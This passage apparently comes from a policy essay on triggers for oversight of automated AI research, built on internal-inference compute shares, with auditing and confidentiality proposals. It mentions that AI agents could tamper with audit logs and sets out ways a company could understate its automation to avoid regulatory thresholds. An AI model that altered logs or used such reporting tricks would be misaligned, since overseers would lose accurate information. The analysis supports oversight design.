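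OpenAI says the law should require it and other companies to track and publicly report their progress toward recursive self-improvement. It doesn't say whether that should include the level of its internal inference share, which it has kept private.

IFP would leave most of this information to voluntary disclosure and focus legal mandates on risk management. It asks companies to publish how they divide compute among training, other research and serving customers, and how much they use for experiments designed by AI and for those designed by people. Voluntary disclosure would probably produce incomplete data, because the companies with the most worrying figures would have the strongest reasons to withhold them.

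### Moving resources once a threshold is passed

IFP also proposes what should happen after an alarm. The proposal responds to a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools to "pace" automated AI development. IFP considers "pace" vague and suggests a more specific meaning. Experts would identify the automated research activities most likely to cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. If a company passed one, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff from those activities to other work, such as serving customers, building new applications, making AI safer or making society more resilient.

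IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, to write the guidelines in advance with advice from companies and outside evaluators. The guidelines would cover the thresholds, the required level of human oversight, and a plan for moving people and chips without ruining the companies. IFP doesn't argue that current automation justifies any of this. It says that paced automated research could still be much faster than today's research, and that governments without a plan might respond to a crisis with something cruder, such as a ban on data centers.

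The proposal fits what happened at OpenAI in August 2026, when researchers moved compute to other models after the company restricted its most advanced one. OpenAI concluded that debates about the pace of AI should also consider how companies can best use the compute that new controls free up. IFP proposes choosing those uses in advance.

Spending shares would be a poor way to check whether a company had complied. Suppose the invented company moves half of its $1.2 billion in internal inference away from risky research. If it uses those chips to serve customers, the internal inference share falls from 15% to 8%. If it uses them to run agents that do safety research, the share stays at 15%, even though the company has done what IFP wants. Serving more customers also brings in revenue, which could pay for more research compute the following year.

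Chan, Winter and colleagues warn that a government could abuse badly designed powers to slow down every company except a favored one. A published numerical threshold would leave less room for favoritism than an official's judgment, but only if companies measured the number the same way.

### Three possible triggers

The comparison below is original analysis. Nobody has proposed these triggers, and their numbers are only examples. All three use internal inference as a share of research compute, because OpenAI has disclosed how fast that share grew.

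- A level trigger goes off when the share passes 10%.
- A growth trigger goes off when the share doubles within six months.
- A confirmed trigger goes off when the share doubles within six months and a separate measure of AI's contribution to research also doubles within a year.

| Trigger | OpenAI in 2026 | Anthropic in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Level | Can't tell, but probably not by August | Can't tell, because it published no share |
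| Growth | Goes off by July | Can't tell |
| Confirmed | Goes off in November, when OpenAI published agents' success rates | Can't tell, though the separate measure rose sharply |

The level trigger can't be applied because there is too little data. OpenAI's hundredfold rise would have taken the share to 10% in July only if the share had started at 0.1%. The earlier estimates from researchers' use of agents put the share between 0.1% and 7.6% in August, below the trigger. The median researcher's use quadrupled by October. If total use also quadrupled and research compute didn't grow, the share was between about 0.5% and 30% in October.

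The level would also be arbitrary. In Cunningham and colleagues' growth model, acceleration becomes self-sustaining at a share of about 51% under one assumption about the value of better AI, but not at any share under another.

A level trigger could instead use research compute as a share of all expenses, for which more data are available. Anthropic would almost certainly not have reached a 50% threshold in the first half of 2026, because it would have had to spend only about 3 cents per dollar of revenue on serving its customers. A few months later, Anthropic declared that its own threshold had been met.

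The growth trigger does better at OpenAI, but it is too sensitive. A hundredfold rise is between six and seven doublings, so the trigger would probably have gone off early in the year, when the share was still a small fraction of 1%. It would also go off at any company that had just started using agents. Ignoring shares below 5% would prevent these alarms, but outsiders would then need to know the share itself, which OpenAI hasn't published.

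The growth trigger isn't sensitive enough when the share is already high. If the share rose from 30% to 50% in six months, a fifth of the company's research compute would have moved to AI labor, but the trigger wouldn't fire because the share hadn't doubled. A rule based on percentage points would catch that rise, though it too would require knowing the share's level.

A growth trigger applied to the research share would have missed the automation of 2026. The share of Anthropic's operating expenses that went to compute fell sharply in the year to the first half of 2026, and the share of OpenAI's compute spending that went to research fell in 2025.

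The confirmed trigger would have gone off at OpenAI because its agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks doubled between March and October. Outsiders could not have seen this until November, about four months after the company disclosed the rise in the share, though OpenAI could have checked sooner with its own records. At Anthropic, the share of research that Claude leads rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. That increase would have been a warning even without spending data.

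Requiring confirmation would screen out many false alarms. If researchers ran agents on useless tasks to look productive, the internal inference share would rise but the success rate wouldn't. But the confirmed trigger would miss a company that automates its last human bottleneck, because the company could speed up dramatically while its share barely changes.

A spending share would therefore be more useful as a trigger for inspections than for limits. If the share doubled, an auditor could ask how much AI labor the company uses, which tasks AI leads, and whether progress has sped up. A false alarm would take up some of the auditor's time but wouldn't halt a research project. Auditors should also be free to investigate when another measure changes first. Anthropic's policy leaves room for such a trigger, since it says earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with less demanding safeguards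 may be sensible.

### Keeping the figures confidential

Because compute figures are commercially sensitive, Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could collect them confidentially and perhaps publish only industry totals. IFP thinks these concerns are manageable, and that public interest in how far companies have automated their research outweighs them. It makes an exception for details of new breakthroughs.

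Industry totals could hide a sharp increase at the company that matters most. Suppose five developers have equal amounts of research compute, and each uses 5% of it for internal inference. If one of them raises its share to 25%, the industry average rises only to 9%. A growth trigger would go off for that company but not for the industry.

A trigger doesn't require publishing the share, however. An auditor could see the exact figure and announce only whether the company had passed the threshold. Outside reviewers already work with some confidential evidence. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, Anthropic shared results from its internal monitoring for signs of accelerating research. METR also had five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of the report.

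This access depends on the company's consent. During METR's later investigation, Anthropic called off a check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety research. A legal trigger would need an auditor whose access the company couldn't withdraw. Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest that governments could require independent auditors inside some AI companies, like the US inspectors who work at nuclear power plants.

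### Checking the figures

A developer's total spending on compute is fairly easy to verify, because cloud providers send bills and auditors already examine accounts, but it is much harder to verify what the chips were used for. Chan and colleagues suggest using software to label each job on a company's computers, and a second system to classify the logs of its AI agents. An auditor could then check the labels on a random sample of jobs.

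Anthropic's plan to log all critical AI development would produce much of the evidence that such an auditor needs. The company intends the logs mainly for finding security threats and worrying behavior by people or models, but the auditor could also use them to identify which jobs were AI systems doing research. The auditor would still have to check that the logs were complete and that no person or AI agent had altered them.

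International agreements would need stronger checks, because a government may not trust another country's auditors. IFP recommends building a fully verifiable data center and testing hardware that could help confirm how operators use their chips. Even then, the countries would have to agree on what counts as AI research.

### The incentive to reclassify spending

If passing a threshold brings inspections or restrictions, a company has a reason to report less automation. Until then, it may be happy to announce that its agents do more and more research, since this impresses customers and investors. Chan and colleagues warn that companies could understate their automation for fear of government intervention. The incentive to do so could be very strong. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve recursive self-improvement.

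In its second year, the invented company spent $1.2 billion on internal inference, or 19% of its $6.2 billion in research compute. If a regulator set a trigger at 15%, the company would need to change little to get below it, and could do so in several ways.

| What the company does | Internal inference as a share of research compute | Does AI do less research? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19% | No |
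| Relabels $0.4 billion of agents' work as data generation | 13% | No |
| Pays a contractor to run $0.4 billion of the agents, and records this as a service | 14% | No |
| Adds a $2 billion training run | 15%, just below the trigger | No |

Relabeling would be hard to prove wrong, because the line between research work and data generation is already unclear, and one job can include both.

The extra training run is a worse problem because the company has reported everything truthfully. It has avoided the trigger by spending more on improving its models, which is the opposite of what a regulator would want. Any trigger based on a share has this weakness, since a company can lower the share by increasing the denominator.

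Regulators could make evasion harder by fixing the definitions before they set a threshold, and by requiring companies to recalculate earlier figures whenever a definition changes. They could count agents that contractors run on a company's behalf. They could also require companies to report the amount of AI labor as well as its share, because a larger training run could lower the share even as the amount rose. These rules would help outsiders compare one year with the next, but someone would still have to decide which jobs count as research.
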